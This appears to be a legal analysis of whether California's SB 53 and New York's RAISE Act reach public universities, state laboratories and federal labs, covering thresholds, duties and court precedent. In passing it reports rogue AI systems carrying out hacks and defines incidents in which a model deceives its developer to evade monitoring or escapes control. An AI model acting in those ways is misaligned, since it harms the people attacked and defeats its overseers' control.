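# Do California's and New York's frontier AI laws cover public universities and government laboratories?

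## What the two laws require, and which public bodies are in question

California and New York each have a law on the safety of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws mainly require disclosure. A developer whose model took more than a set amount of computing to train must publish some facts about it and report serious incidents to the state. Developers with large revenues must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it.

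Both laws impose duties on any "person" who trains a large enough model. Public debate has mostly been about companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, but state universities and government laboratories also train AI models, and both states have plans for shared public computers that AI researchers could use. No court appears to have ruled on whether either law covers these bodies.

The laws resemble each other because New York largely adopted California's text. SB 53 was the first state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. It is a pared-down successor to SB 1047, a stricter bill that Newsom vetoed. New York's legislature had passed a rather different bill, which Governor Kathy Hochul approved on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's, according to the law firm Davis Polk. She signed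 the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Most of the definitions now match word for word. Illinois has since enacted its own frontier AI law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two.

### Who counts as a frontier developer

Both laws apply to a "frontier developer", meaning a person who has trained or begun to train a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, the amount of computing that makes it one. A public body could fall outside this definition by failing any one of its tests.

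Under both laws, the developer must be a "person." California's SB 53 does not define the word (*California SB 53*, 2025, full text in AGORA, a database of AI laws). New York's law defines it with a list of private entities that ends with "any other nongovernmental organization or group of persons acting in concert" (New York State Senate, *Section 1420 Definitions*, 2026).

The trained model must be a foundation model, meaning a general-purpose model that learned from broad data and that people can adapt to many different tasks. The models behind chatbots clearly fit this definition. A weather model trained only on atmospheric records probably does not, however much computing power its training uses. Some of the largest models at scientific laboratories may be similarly specialized, so they may also fall outside the definition.

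The foundation model must also have taken more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train. This total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. For example, a laboratory that used 8 × 10^25 operations on a first run and 3 × 10^25 on later reinforcement learning would have a frontier model, because the total is 1.1 × 10^26. Someone who has started training and intends to exceed the threshold is already a frontier developer.

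The definitions are less clear about a group that modifies a model somebody else trained, as university researchers often do. If a university fine-tunes a freely downloadable model that a company trained with more than 10^26 operations, the original training run counts toward the total, so the university arguably now has a frontier model of its own. But the definition of frontier developer refers to the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use," and the university used only a small fraction of that total. The more natural reading is that the university is not a frontier developer, though neither law settles the point expressly.

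Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the RAISE Act applies to a model only if its development, deployment or operation takes place at least partly in New York. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, notes that SB 53 has no equivalent limit and may reach developers outside California.

### When a frontier developer is "large"

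The heavier duties apply to a "large frontier developer," which is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is a person that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under common control with it.

Neither law defines "gross revenues," and the phrase fits a company better than a university. Tuition and hospital income seem to count as revenue, but research grants and state appropriations are more debatable. The University of California, which runs several hospital systems and takes in tens of billions of dollars a year, would meet the revenue threshold under almost any method of counting. For a small campus or a single laboratory, the result could depend on the method.

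The affiliate rule makes this harder. In New York an affiliate must itself be a "person," and so nongovernmental, which means the state's own revenue would not count toward that of a laboratory it controls. In California, whether the state's revenue counts depends on whether the state is a "person." If it is, even a tiny state laboratory might count as large, because the state controls it. That is an inference from the definitions, and it may be a reason to doubt that the legislature had state bodies in mind when it wrote them.

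According to the Future of Privacy Forum, New York's original bill applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing. The 2026 amendment replaced this threshold with California's revenue test. The change is significant for a large university because revenue reflects the size of the whole organization, including any hospitals, rather than how much AI work it does. A university with a modest AI program could therefore become a "large" developer with its first frontier model, provided the law applied to it at all.

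These thresholds may change. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, after taking input from academics and governmental entities, among others, but only the legislature can adopt them. AB 1, a bill that Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced on 7 December 2026, would lower the compute threshold tenfold, to 10^25 operations, according to *RTFB*, a close reading of the bill by Mowshowitz (2026). The bill is not law, but a threshold that low would make the question of whether public bodies are covered more pressing.

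### What every frontier developer must do

One duty arises when a developer deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. A developer "deploys" a model by letting a third party use, modify or copy it, or build it into other software. Posting a model's weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts) for anyone to download would count, but keeping the model in-house or giving it to outsiders mainly so that they can develop or evaluate it would not. A university that trained a frontier model purely for its own researchers might therefore never deploy it in the legal sense.

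A developer that does deploy must publish a transparency report on its website. The required contents are modest:

- the developer's website and a way for people to contact it;
- the model's release date;
- the languages it supports and the kinds of output it produces;
- its intended uses, and any general restrictions or conditions on use.

The New York State Senate's *Section 1421 Transparency requirements* (2026) contains the same list. California Assembly committee staff described this as a "high-level" report for developers that meet only the compute threshold. A system card or model card, the technical summary that many developers already publish with a new model, is enough if it contains the listed items. The Future of Privacy Forum's explainer lists summaries of risk assessments among the contents of every developer's report, but the statute requires them only from large developers.

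The duty to report critical safety incidents applies whether or not the developer has deployed the model. It is based on catastrophic risk, which both laws define as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or the equivalent of a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government.

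The term "critical safety incident" covers actual harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers theft of a model's weights, tampering with them, or loss of control of a model, if death or bodily injury results. Finally, it covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception materially raises catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it.

California gives the developer 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York allows 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1422*). If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states require the developer to report it within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, such as the police.

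Few incidents will meet these high thresholds. SB 53 did not cover the first hacks by rogue AI systems, one of which involved OpenAI (Pho, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). Newsom responded in September with *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), which sought advice on widening the definition to include a range of loss-of-control incidents. The resulting recommendations, which would need legislation, include broader incident reporting, mandatory independent testing and a state power to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

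Also, no frontier developer may make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A statement made in good faith that was reasonable under the circumstances is not a violation.

Only California's law includes whistleblower rules. They cover employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks. A frontier developer may not stop these employees from reporting a specific and substantial danger, or a breach of the law, to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable manager, and may not punish them for doing so. It must also notify them of their rights.

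### What large frontier developers must add

A large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework." The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer decides that a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does in response, whether it uses outside assessors, and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

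Its transparency reports must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which third parties took part. It may not make false or misleading statements about whether it is following its own framework.

The requirement on internal use could be the most demanding one for a research institution. A large developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its frontier models internally, normally every three months. California lets the developer specify a different reasonable schedule, while in New York the state's office has to agree to it. A university that never released its model would not have to publish a transparency report, but it would still have to send these summaries.

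### Enforcement and penalties

In California, only large frontier developers face civil penalties, which depend on the severity of the violation and can reach $1 million per violation. Developers can be penalized for failing to publish or transmit required documents, making false statements, failing to report incidents, or breaching their own frameworks. Only the Attorney General can sue to recover the penalties.

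A developer that meets the compute test but has revenues of $500 million or less must report incidents, but SB 53 sets no fine for failing to do so. Covered employees, however, can sue any frontier developer for retaliation, seek an injunction, and recover attorney's fees if they win. If SB 53 applied to a smaller public laboratory, the laboratory would face more legal risk from employee lawsuits than from the Attorney General.

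New York's penalties are higher for repeat offenders. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026), the state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Here too, only large frontier developers are liable, and the law creates no private right to sue. Morrison Foerster notes that the unamended version set the maximums at $10 million and $30 million.

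New York also requires developers to register, which California does not. The New York State Senate's *Section 1428 Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the regulator's costs. The statement must give the developer's names and addresses, three points of contact and, for companies, the major owners. The developer must renew it every two years, or sooner if the model changes hands or the information materially changes.

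The fee is a pro rata share of the state's cost of administering the law. The section does not specify how to work out the shares, whether by revenue, by number of models or equally among developers. A developer that fails to file, or fails to correct false information, faces a civil penalty of $1,000 a day, and the regulator can also collect any unpaid fee. The regulator must first give notice and hold a hearing. A full year without filing would cost up to $365,000 on top of the fee.

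The regulator is a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, with power to make rules. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) gives its name as the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, and also covers the Attorney General's new enforcement team. Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026) dates that hire to September 2026. The registration portal opened on 10 November (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026), and large developers have until 1 January 2027 to file. The office must publish a list of those that file. Any public body that considered itself a large frontier developer in New York would have to appear on it, so the list may be the earliest evidence of how such bodies read the law in practice.

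### The bodies in question

"Public body" is a loose term. An institution's legal position depends on who owns it, who runs it, and whether it is legally separate from the government, so the table sorts institutions by these criteria. It includes private universities for comparison because they do similar research but are not part of any government.

| Kind of body | Example | Who owns or runs it | Main uncertainty |
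|---|---|---|---|
| Public university | University of California (UC) | The Regents, a corporation under the state constitution | Whether a state corporation is a "person" in California |
| State agency laboratory | Wadsworth Center, Albany | New York's Department of Health | Whether a law that binds "persons" binds the state itself |
| Private university | Stanford University | A private board of trustees | Whether it trains at the required scale |
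| Nonprofit consortium | Empire AI consortium | A not-for-profit corporation that manages a state-owned computing facility at the University at Buffalo | Who the developer is when members share a machine |
| Federal laboratory run by federal staff | NASA's Ames Research Center, California | The US government | Whether a state may regulate it at all |
| Federal laboratory run by a contractor | Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory | The US Department of Energy owns it; UC runs it under contract | Whether the contractor shares the federal government's protection |

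Some institutions belong in more than one row. The Regents, a single corporation, govern a public university and run a federal laboratory, so the answer might differ between a model trained on campus and one trained at Berkeley Lab. The State University of New York (SUNY) is a public university whose Buffalo campus hosts the Empire AI facility. Its Binghamton campus is getting a $55 million AI research center, according to Chip Dispatch. CalCompute, the public computing cluster that SB 53 proposes, would sit within UC if possible. Who would count as the developer of a model trained there is a separate question.

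### The competing views

One view is that public bodies fall outside both laws. New York's definition of "person" does not extend beyond nongovernmental organizations. For California's law, the argument is that a general word like "person" does not normally include the state or its agencies unless the legislature clearly says so.

The opposing view is that California's law covers public universities, though New York's does not. SB 53 contains no such limit and no exemption for universities, and it directs courts to construe it liberally to carry out its purposes. The Regents of the University of California (UC) are a corporation that can own property, sign contracts and go to court. On this reading, UC would owe the same duties as a company if it trained a frontier model.

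A more practical position is that the dispute is moot, because no public body trains general-purpose models with close to 10^26 operations. If so, the wording would matter only if a public body later trained a model at that scale, or if a future law set a lower threshold.

People also disagree about what the law should be. New York exempts academic research at accredited public and private colleges and universities in the state, along with Empire AI. Supporters of this approach worry that rules written for large companies would burden open science. The argument against it is that a model capable of helping someone build a biological weapon is just as dangerous when it comes from a university.

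## The argument that government bodies fall outside both laws

The argument that government bodies fall outside the law is stronger in New York than in California. In New York, it rests on the law's definition of "person", which is hard to read as including a government body. California's SB 53 does not define the term, so the argument there depends on a rule that the state's courts use to decide whether general language binds the government.

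### New York's definition of "person"

The definition in section 1420(14) of the General Business Law, as the New York State Senate publishes it, lists individuals, proprietorships, firms, partnerships, joint ventures, syndicates, business trusts, companies, corporations, limited liability companies, associations and committees. It ends with "any other nongovernmental organization or group of persons acting in concert."

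Much depends on the word "other." Suppose a railway bars "dogs, cats or any other uncaged animal." Most passengers would conclude that a cat in a carrier may travel, because the phrase treats dogs and cats as examples of uncaged animals. New York's definition has the same structure, and the argument from it has four steps:

1. The definition says what "person" means, not merely what it includes, so a body that does not fit the definition is not a person.
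2. The closing phrase admits only nongovernmental organizations.
3. The word "other" treats the organizations named earlier as nongovernmental too.
4. A government body therefore cannot qualify through the closing phrase or through an earlier word such as "corporation."

SUNY and the City University of New York (CUNY) are public institutions, and the governor appoints most of the trustees of each. Neither is a nongovernmental organization in any ordinary sense, so on this reading neither is a person. The Wadsworth Center is an easier case because it is part of the state's Department of Health, and nothing in the list resembles a government department. A federal agency is outside the definition for the same reason, regardless of whether the Constitution would allow New York to regulate it. The argument does not apply to a private company that runs a federal laboratory, because companies are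 on the list.

The word "individual" may create a loophole. Every SUNY professor is an individual, and a laboratory team is arguably a "group of persons acting in concert," so a literal reading of the definition might let the state treat the researchers as the developer but not their university. There is some precedent for separating officials from their agencies. In *Wells v. One2One Learning* (2006), a case about false claims for public money, the California Supreme Court accepted that individual officials were "persons" even though public agencies were not.

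But a government body can act only through individuals, so the literal reading would leave the word "nongovernmental" with almost no effect. It also fits poorly with the rest of the law, because the institution normally pays for the computing and controls the model, and no professor would meet the $500 million revenue threshold.

### Does it matter that SUNY and CUNY are corporations?

SUNY and CUNY are legally corporations, and "corporation" appears in the list without qualification. New York has many other public corporations, including the Metropolitan Transportation Authority, which runs New York City's subway. Someone who favors broad coverage could argue that "nongovernmental" describes only the organizations in the closing phrase, and that "corporation" keeps its full meaning.

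This reading gives the word "other" no effect. It would also make coverage depend on legal form in a way that is hard to justify. Even if SUNY and the Wadsworth Center trained identical models, SUNY would be a person because the legislature made it a corporation, while the Wadsworth Center would not because it is a division of a department.

In *Stone v. Alameda Health System* (Corrigan, 2024), California's highest court unanimously held that a similar list in the state's Labor Code leaves out public employers. The Code defines "person" to mean, among other things, any corporation, association or organization. Two hospital workers had sued a public hospital authority over missed meal and rest breaks. The court reasoned in part that such terms usually describe private bodies, and that the Code uses "means," which normally closes a list, where other statutes use "includes," which leaves it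 open.

The Labor Code's definition lacks the word "nongovernmental," so New York's wording supports exclusion more clearly. New York's courts do not have to follow a California decision, but they could find its reasoning persuasive.

### Why exempt a body that the law does not cover?

A better objection is that New York's exemptions mention public colleges and name Empire AI's institute. The legislature would not have needed to exempt public bodies if they were never "persons."

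Lawyers call this an argument from surplusage. Courts presume that a legislature has a reason for every provision it enacts, so they prefer a reading that gives each provision some effect. Here, a court following that principle would read "person" broadly enough to include at least some public bodies, so that the exemptions have an effect.

The usual reply is that legislatures often exempt a body out of caution. Caution would make sense for Empire AI, because the institute belongs to the state but the consortium that manages it includes private universities such as Cornell and Columbia. A lawyer for the project could not be certain how a court would classify everyone involved, and an express exemption easily removes that doubt.

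The exemption for colleges would still have an effect if public bodies were outside the law, because private universities are clearly "persons." Only its reference to public institutions would be redundant. A drafter might well include that reference anyway, since exempting only private universities could suggest that the law covered public ones.

*Stone* offers some support for this reply. The California Employment Lawyers Association pointed to a clause that spared the state's labor agency certain penalties for its own failures to act. The association argued that the clause made sense only if public employers were otherwise liable. Corrigan disagreed, finding that the clause had the narrower purpose of protecting the agency in its role as an enforcer. The opinion also quoted an older decision's statement that "an intention to legislate by implication is not to be presumed."

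However, in the same Corrigan opinion, the court also used an exemption as evidence that the hospital authority was a public body. The authority's founding statute excused it from the state's public records law, and the court inferred that the law would otherwise have applied. The court thus gave weight to an exemption only when other evidence pointed the same way, so the outcome in New York is open to argument.

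The deciding point is probably that the rule against surplus words also applies to the definition. Reading "corporation" broadly gives the exemptions more effect, but it leaves "other" with no effect and "nongovernmental" with very little. Since either reading makes some provision partly redundant, a court would have good reason to follow the provision that directly addresses who is a person.

Whether SUNY is a person could matter if a campus trained a frontier model and sold access to it. If SUNY is a person, it needs the exemption, which is for academic research, so the campus might owe the same duties as a company. If SUNY is not a person, it owes nothing under the law, whatever it does with the model.

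### California's rule on general words

California's courts have long been reluctant to apply general statutory language to the government. *Stone v. Alameda Health System, One Year Later* (2025), a post on the California Public Agency Labor & Employment Blog, traces the principle to English common law. It quotes *Mayrhofer v. Board of Education*, an 1891 California decision which held that general words "ought not to include the government" unless the text clearly covers it. Under this rule, a law that regulates "any person" or "any employer" does not automatically regulate the state.

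The rule excludes government bodies from a law only if including them would infringe "sovereign governmental powers," the powers and functions a body has because it is part of the government, such as levying taxes or providing public education. Where a law would not interfere with these, courts may conclude that the legislature meant its general words to cover public bodies too.

Courts use both the rule and its limit as aids to interpretation when the legislature's intention is unclear. Evidence of that intention in the statute's text, structure or history takes priority. To decide whether SB 53 covers a public university, a court would therefore look for such evidence first, and might consider sovereign powers only if it found too little.

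### Two cases about the University of California

Courts have ruled both for and against UC on this question. In a case it lost in 1976, UC had invested part of its endowment in a loan to Phil and Jo Regan, secured by their royalties from oil and gas lands in Texas. Under a refinanced loan of $225,000, the Regans paid 6% interest, and UC received an option to buy a quarter of the royalties for $100. The Regans argued that the interest and the option together exceeded the legal limit on interest.

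California's usury laws bind any "person, company, association or corporation" and do not mention the state. In *Regents of University of California v. Superior Court*, Wright (1976) held that they applied to UC because, in lending money, the university was acting no differently from a private university, company or individual investor. Its investment decisions were not connected closely enough with its educational work to share any protection that work might have.

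UC won *California Medical Association v. Regents of the University of California* (2000) in the California Court of Appeal. UCLA had bought a hospital in Santa Monica in 1995 and later decided that only its own faculty would provide anesthesia there. A group of private anesthesiologists sued, relying on a law that bars corporations from practicing medicine and on the unfair competition law, which allows suits against a "person" who competes unlawfully or unfairly.

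The California Court of Appeal ruled for UC on both points. The ban on corporate medicine did not apply because it would interfere with UCLA's teaching and research, which the court called the medical center's "core governmental function." The court held this even though UCLA competed with private doctors for paying patients and 96% of its hospital system's operating budget came from clinical income. UC also could not be sued for unfair competition because it was a "public entity" and therefore not a "person."

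The second ruling especially helps the argument that SB 53 leaves UC out. The unfair competition law's definition of "person" expressly includes corporations, and the Regents are a corporation, yet the court held that UC was not covered. But the court explained this in one sentence, relying on earlier cases about the state lottery, a county and other public bodies. It was also an intermediate court reviewing a preliminary injunction before trial, although it decided this point as a matter of law.

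The two cases suggest that whether UC is protected could depend on what it was doing. Training a frontier model to study how such models work looks like research, which state law makes one of UC's main purposes, while training one to sell access looks more like the loan to the Regans. Many projects would combine the two, such as a university licensing a research model to a company to recover its costs. The ruling on UCLA's paying patients suggests that earning money from a research activity does not by itself remove the protection.

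### When the text of the law is enough

The California Supreme Court's more recent decisions rely less on sovereign powers and more on the wording and history of each statute. *Wells* concerned three charter schools that taught students at home over the internet. Students and parents used the state's False Claims Act to sue the schools, the company behind them and the public school districts that had chartered them. They alleged that the schools had collected public money, which depended on attendance, without providing the instruction and equipment they had promised.

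The California Supreme Court held that the districts were not "persons" under that Act. The Act's definition listed corporations, associations and organizations, but no term commonly used for a public agency. Elsewhere, the Act expressly named the state and its political subdivisions as possible victims of fraud. The bill originally listed districts, counties and the state as persons, but the legislature removed them before passing it.

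The court also considered the penalties. A losing district could have owed three times the damage it caused, plus up to $10,000 for each false claim. The court thought this could cripple districts that had limited power to raise taxes and a constitutional duty to provide free education. It would not assume the legislature intended this result without saying so.

The charter schools and their operators lost on the same question. They argued that they shared the districts' protection because they were part of the public school system. The California Supreme Court disagreed because independent corporations and organizations ran the schools and had their own legal and financial responsibilities. Public funding and a public purpose alone therefore do not exempt a private nonprofit from a law of this kind. A nonprofit that trained a frontier model with a state grant would probably still be a "person."

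*Stone* extended this approach to a body whose status was less obvious. The hospital authority's founding statute described it as separate from the county and not a county agency. The workers argued that it was too independent to be part of the government, and that it had no sovereign powers for the Labor Code to infringe. Corrigan replied that a public body can be outside the law without being a division of a state or local government or having powers such as taxation. The court did not need to consider sovereign powers, because the text and history already showed that the legislature had meant to exclude public employers.

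In *Stone*, the court described the sovereign powers doctrine as well established and kept it for cases where the legislature's intent is unclear. It rejected the idea that a public body must always show an infringement of sovereign powers to be exempt from a general law. The Law360 commentary *Calif. Ruling May Shield Public Employers From Labor Claims* therefore seems to go too far in suggesting that the court "may have eviscerated the sovereign powers doctrine."

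Lower courts have since applied *Stone* to other statutes. The closest parallel to SB 53 is *Krug v. Board of Trustees of the California State University*, in which a professor sought repayment for supplies and equipment he needed to teach from home during the COVID-19 pandemic. The statute he relied on requires an "employer" to reimburse such costs but does not specify whether that includes public employers. An appeal court first ruled for the university, largely on the basis of sovereign powers. The California Supreme Court sent the case back for reconsideration in light of *Stone*, according to *Labor Code Expense Reimbursement Requirements Do Not Apply to Public Employers*, a note from Liebert Cassidy Whitmore, a law firm that represents public agencies. In April 2025 the appeal court ruled for the university again, as CalChamber's *Labor Code’s Requirement to Reimburse Work Expenses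 Not Applicable to Public Employers* reports.

If SB 53 does not cover UC, a UC researcher who reported a dangerous model could not use its protection against retaliation and would have to rely on some other law. A similar problem arose in *Ryan v. County of Los Angeles* (2025), where a jury had awarded a county surgeon $2.1 million for retaliation under the False Claims Act. The appeal court held that the county was entitled to judgment on that claim because of *Wells*, according to the law firm Horvitz & Levy. But it allowed a claim under a different whistleblower law to go ahead. That law expressly included some public health facilities, and its legislative history mentioned possible costs to public hospitals, according to the California Public Agency Labor & Employment Blog.

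### How the cases apply to SB 53

There are good reasons to think SB 53 leaves out public bodies. The law gives state agencies several jobs, such as receiving incident reports and recommending new definitions, but nowhere states that a state agency can be a frontier developer. The California legislature can also name UC explicitly when it wants to regulate it. For example, Corrigan cites a 2022 law on meal and rest breaks for health workers that names the Regents among the public employers it covers.

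SB 53's penalties also support this reading. California law protects public bodies from punitive damages, and in both *Wells* and *Stone* the court treated that policy as a reason not to read a penalty statute as covering public bodies by implication. Corrigan observed that fining public bodies to pay for the state's enforcement work would "simply rob Peter to pay Paul." A penalty of up to $1 million against UC could raise the same concern.

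*Wells* and *Stone* are harder to apply to SB 53 because both interpreted definitions of "person," which SB 53 lacks. A court would have less text to interpret and might find the legislature's intent unclear. It would then have to ask whether SB 53 infringes UC's sovereign powers. Most of the law's duties are fairly light. Publishing a description of a model or reporting a serious incident does not prevent a university from doing research. By contrast, the ban on corporate medicine would have stopped UCLA from running its hospitals as it did.

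*Krug* helps with this problem because it applied *Stone* to the undefined word "employer." However, it is a Labor Code case, and legislative committees have said for decades that the Labor Code covers only private employers unless it provides otherwise. SB 53's whistleblower rules are in the Labor Code, but its duties on transparency and incident reporting are in the Business and Professions Code. A court might apply the presumption less readily to that code, although it also contains the unfair competition law, which does not cover UC.

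### The definition in SB 1047

Those who think California meant to leave public bodies out can also point to SB 1047, the vetoed predecessor of SB 53. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined "person" in exactly the words New York now uses, including "any other nongovernmental organization." A "developer" under SB 1047 had to be a person, so the argument from New York's wording would have applied to that bill as well.

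The legislature had public research in mind when it passed SB 1047. It praised California's "remarkable public and private universities" in the bill's findings and proposed an earlier version of CalCompute. The bill would also have required any person who operated a large computing cluster to check whether customers planned to train a model covered by the bill. Under the bill's definition of "person," a public university that ran such a cluster would not have had this duty.

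SB 53 is narrower than the earlier bill in most respects, so it would be odd for the legislature to have extended its coverage to state universities without saying so. On this view, Wiener and the legislature probably still had private developers in mind, and the missing definition does not show a change of policy.

But omitting a definition limited to nongovernmental bodies could also suggest that the legislature no longer wanted that limit. In *Wells*, the California Supreme Court reasoned similarly, treating the removal of public bodies from a draft as evidence that the legislature did not want to cover them. The comparison is imperfect because the legislature in *Wells* changed a single bill before passing it, whereas SB 53 was a new bill in a later session.

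Committee records for SB 53 could be better evidence than either inference. In *Stone*, Corrigan found it significant that a fiscal analysis of the penalty law mentioned new revenue for the state but no costs to public employers. In *Ryan*, expected costs to public hospitals helped show that a law covered them. An analysis of SB 53 that estimated UC's compliance costs would seriously weaken the case for exclusion, while one that considered only private developers' costs would support it.

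## The argument that California's law reaches the University of California

The case for covering UC starts with the fact that SB 53 neither defines "person" nor exempts universities or state bodies. The Regents are a corporation, so UC is a legal person in the ordinary sense. Excluding UC would therefore require some other limit, such as the courts' rule on when general words in a statute cover the government.

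Other parts of the act give this reading some support. In the enacted text in AGORA, the section on CalCompute calls for a description of any planned partnerships with "nongovernmental entities." Courts often infer that a legislature acted deliberately when it used a limiting word in one provision and left it out of another. The act also requires frontier developers to give a "natural person" a way to contact them, which suggests that "person" alone includes organizations.

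The definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government but not of the state. That could mean the legislature expected the law to cover state activity. The inference is weak, because the federal exclusion also makes sense for a private company whose model the military uses.

### Was a definition ever in the bill?

CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) collects the bill's versions from January to September 2025. None of them defines "person," so the legislature did not remove a definition from SB 53 itself. It did change the group of regulated developers several times.

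| Version | Who the bill would have regulated |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | Nobody; the bill only stated an intention to legislate |
| February | A "person" who trained a foundation model with computing worth at least $100 million |
| 8 July | A "person" who trained one with more than 10^26 operations |
| 17 July | The same, if the person also had revenues above $100 million |
| 2 September | The same, with the revenue threshold raised to $500 million |
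| 5 September (final wording) | Any "person" above the compute threshold, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue |

The committee analyses do not appear to explain the missing definition of "person." The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), written for a hearing in July, lists eight defined terms, but not "person." The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53* (2025) called the April definition of "developer" narrow, but only because of the $100 million computing threshold. It did not mention any limit on the type of organization.

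Supporters of broad coverage can argue that the omission was deliberate, because the drafters had evidently consulted SB 1047, which contained a narrower definition. The February version of SB 53 refers to "covered models and covered model derivatives," terms that SB 1047 defined but SB 53 never did.

But that leftover phrase also suggests that the bill was drafted in haste. A drafter who copied undefined terms into a new bill probably did not consider every definition carefully, and the legislature did not remove the phrase until late May.

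SB 53's lack of a definition of "person" may also have a more ordinary explanation. SB 1047 placed developers' duties in the Business and Professions Code and supplied its own definition of "person." The early versions of SB 53 regulated developers only through whistleblower rules in the Labor Code, which already had a general definition. The California Supreme Court had held in *Stone* a few months earlier that this definition leaves out public employers, so the drafters did not need another. In July 2025, Wiener added the transparency duties and the definition of "large developer" to the bill, placing both in the Business and Professions Code, but did not add a definition of "person."

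This account is an inference from the order of the versions. It seems more likely than a deliberate decision to regulate state universities, because such a decision would have been a significant change from SB 1047 and would probably have appeared in the analyses.

The Business and Professions Code is unlikely to supply the missing definition. Its chapters often have their own definitions, and the one in the unfair competition law applies only to that law. A definition for the whole code would help the case for covering UC only if it mentioned public bodies. Lists that name corporations and associations were not enough in *Wells*, in *Stone*, or in the anesthesiologists' case against UC.

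### Purpose and the comparison with Stanford

SB 53 provides that it "shall be liberally construed to effectuate its purposes," one of which is to alert policymakers and the public to serious risks from the most advanced AI systems. Excluding a model because a public university trained it would make the law less effective at alerting them.

Excluding UC from SB 53 could create an odd difference between public and private universities. Stanford is private and plainly a "person," its revenue is well above $500 million, and SB 53 has no research exemption, so Stanford would be a large frontier developer if it trained a frontier model purely for research. If UC is outside the law, a team at Berkeley could train an identical model and have no obligations under it. In the 1976 usury case, the California Supreme Court refused to treat UC differently from a private university that made the same kind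 of loan.

However, a liberal construction clause does not show that the legislature meant to regulate the government. It only requires courts to favor a law's purposes when the wording is open. California's False Claims Act has such a clause too, and the court still held in *Wells* that public school districts were not "persons" under that Act.

### Would the duties interfere with UC's public functions?

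The strongest argument for coverage may be that SB 53 requires too little to infringe UC's sovereign powers. Even if a court applies the rule on general words, it protects UC only where the law would infringe those powers. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the final bill as "very light-touch" and noted that it sets no particular standards for the disclosures.

The Regents would write their own frontier AI framework and could change it at any time, provided they published their reasons. UC would not need the state's permission to train or release a model, so the law would interfere little with its teaching and research.

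Some other duties would affect UC's management more directly. The framework must cover internal governance, and UC would have to follow it. A large developer must also run an anonymous reporting process for covered employees, with monthly updates to each person who reports a concern and quarterly briefings for officers and directors. UC could argue that the state is telling the Regents how to supervise their researchers. That argument has some force, but it does not apply to a short public description of a model or to an incident report.

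### UC's revenue

If the University of California (UC) is a "person," it would become a large frontier developer with its first frontier model. UC reported about $57 billion from the six sources below in the 2024–25 fiscal year.

| Source | Amount | Does it count as "gross revenues"? |
|---|---|---|
| Medical centers, educational activities and auxiliary enterprises | $34.85 billion | Almost certainly, since most of it is payment for services |
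| Grants and contracts | $8.65 billion | Probably, since sponsors pay for research |
| Tuition and fees, net | $5.96 billion | Almost certainly |
| State educational appropriations | $4.82 billion | Debatable |
| Private gifts, net | $2.17 billion | Debatable |
| Federal Pell Grants | $0.60 billion | Debatable, since this is aid for students |

"Gross revenues" usually means income before expenses. State appropriations are the hardest to classify because they resemble money an owner puts into its own institution.

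UC could argue for a lower figure by counting only operating revenue. UC explains that external reporting rules class state appropriations, private gifts and investment income as "nonoperating" revenues, even though the university relies heavily on them for its operations. The obvious reply is that nonoperating revenue is still revenue, and that SB 53 does not include the word "operating."

The argument makes no difference for UC, which would remain far above the $500 million threshold without any state money. Tuition alone is almost 12 times the threshold. The University of California's *Budget for Current Operations Overview* estimates a budget of $56 billion for 2025–26, with less than 9% from the state's general fund.

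The campuses are not separate corporations, so if a small campus such as UC Merced trained a frontier model, the Regents would be the developer and the revenue of the whole system would count, not just that of the campus.

### Does the state constitution protect UC?

UC has a defense that most public bodies lack. Article IX, section 9 of the California constitution makes the university a public trust and gives the Regents "full powers of organization and government." It lets the legislature control the university only for a few purposes, such as protecting its funds, enforcing the terms of its endowments and requiring competitive bidding. UC describes the Regents as an independent governing board.

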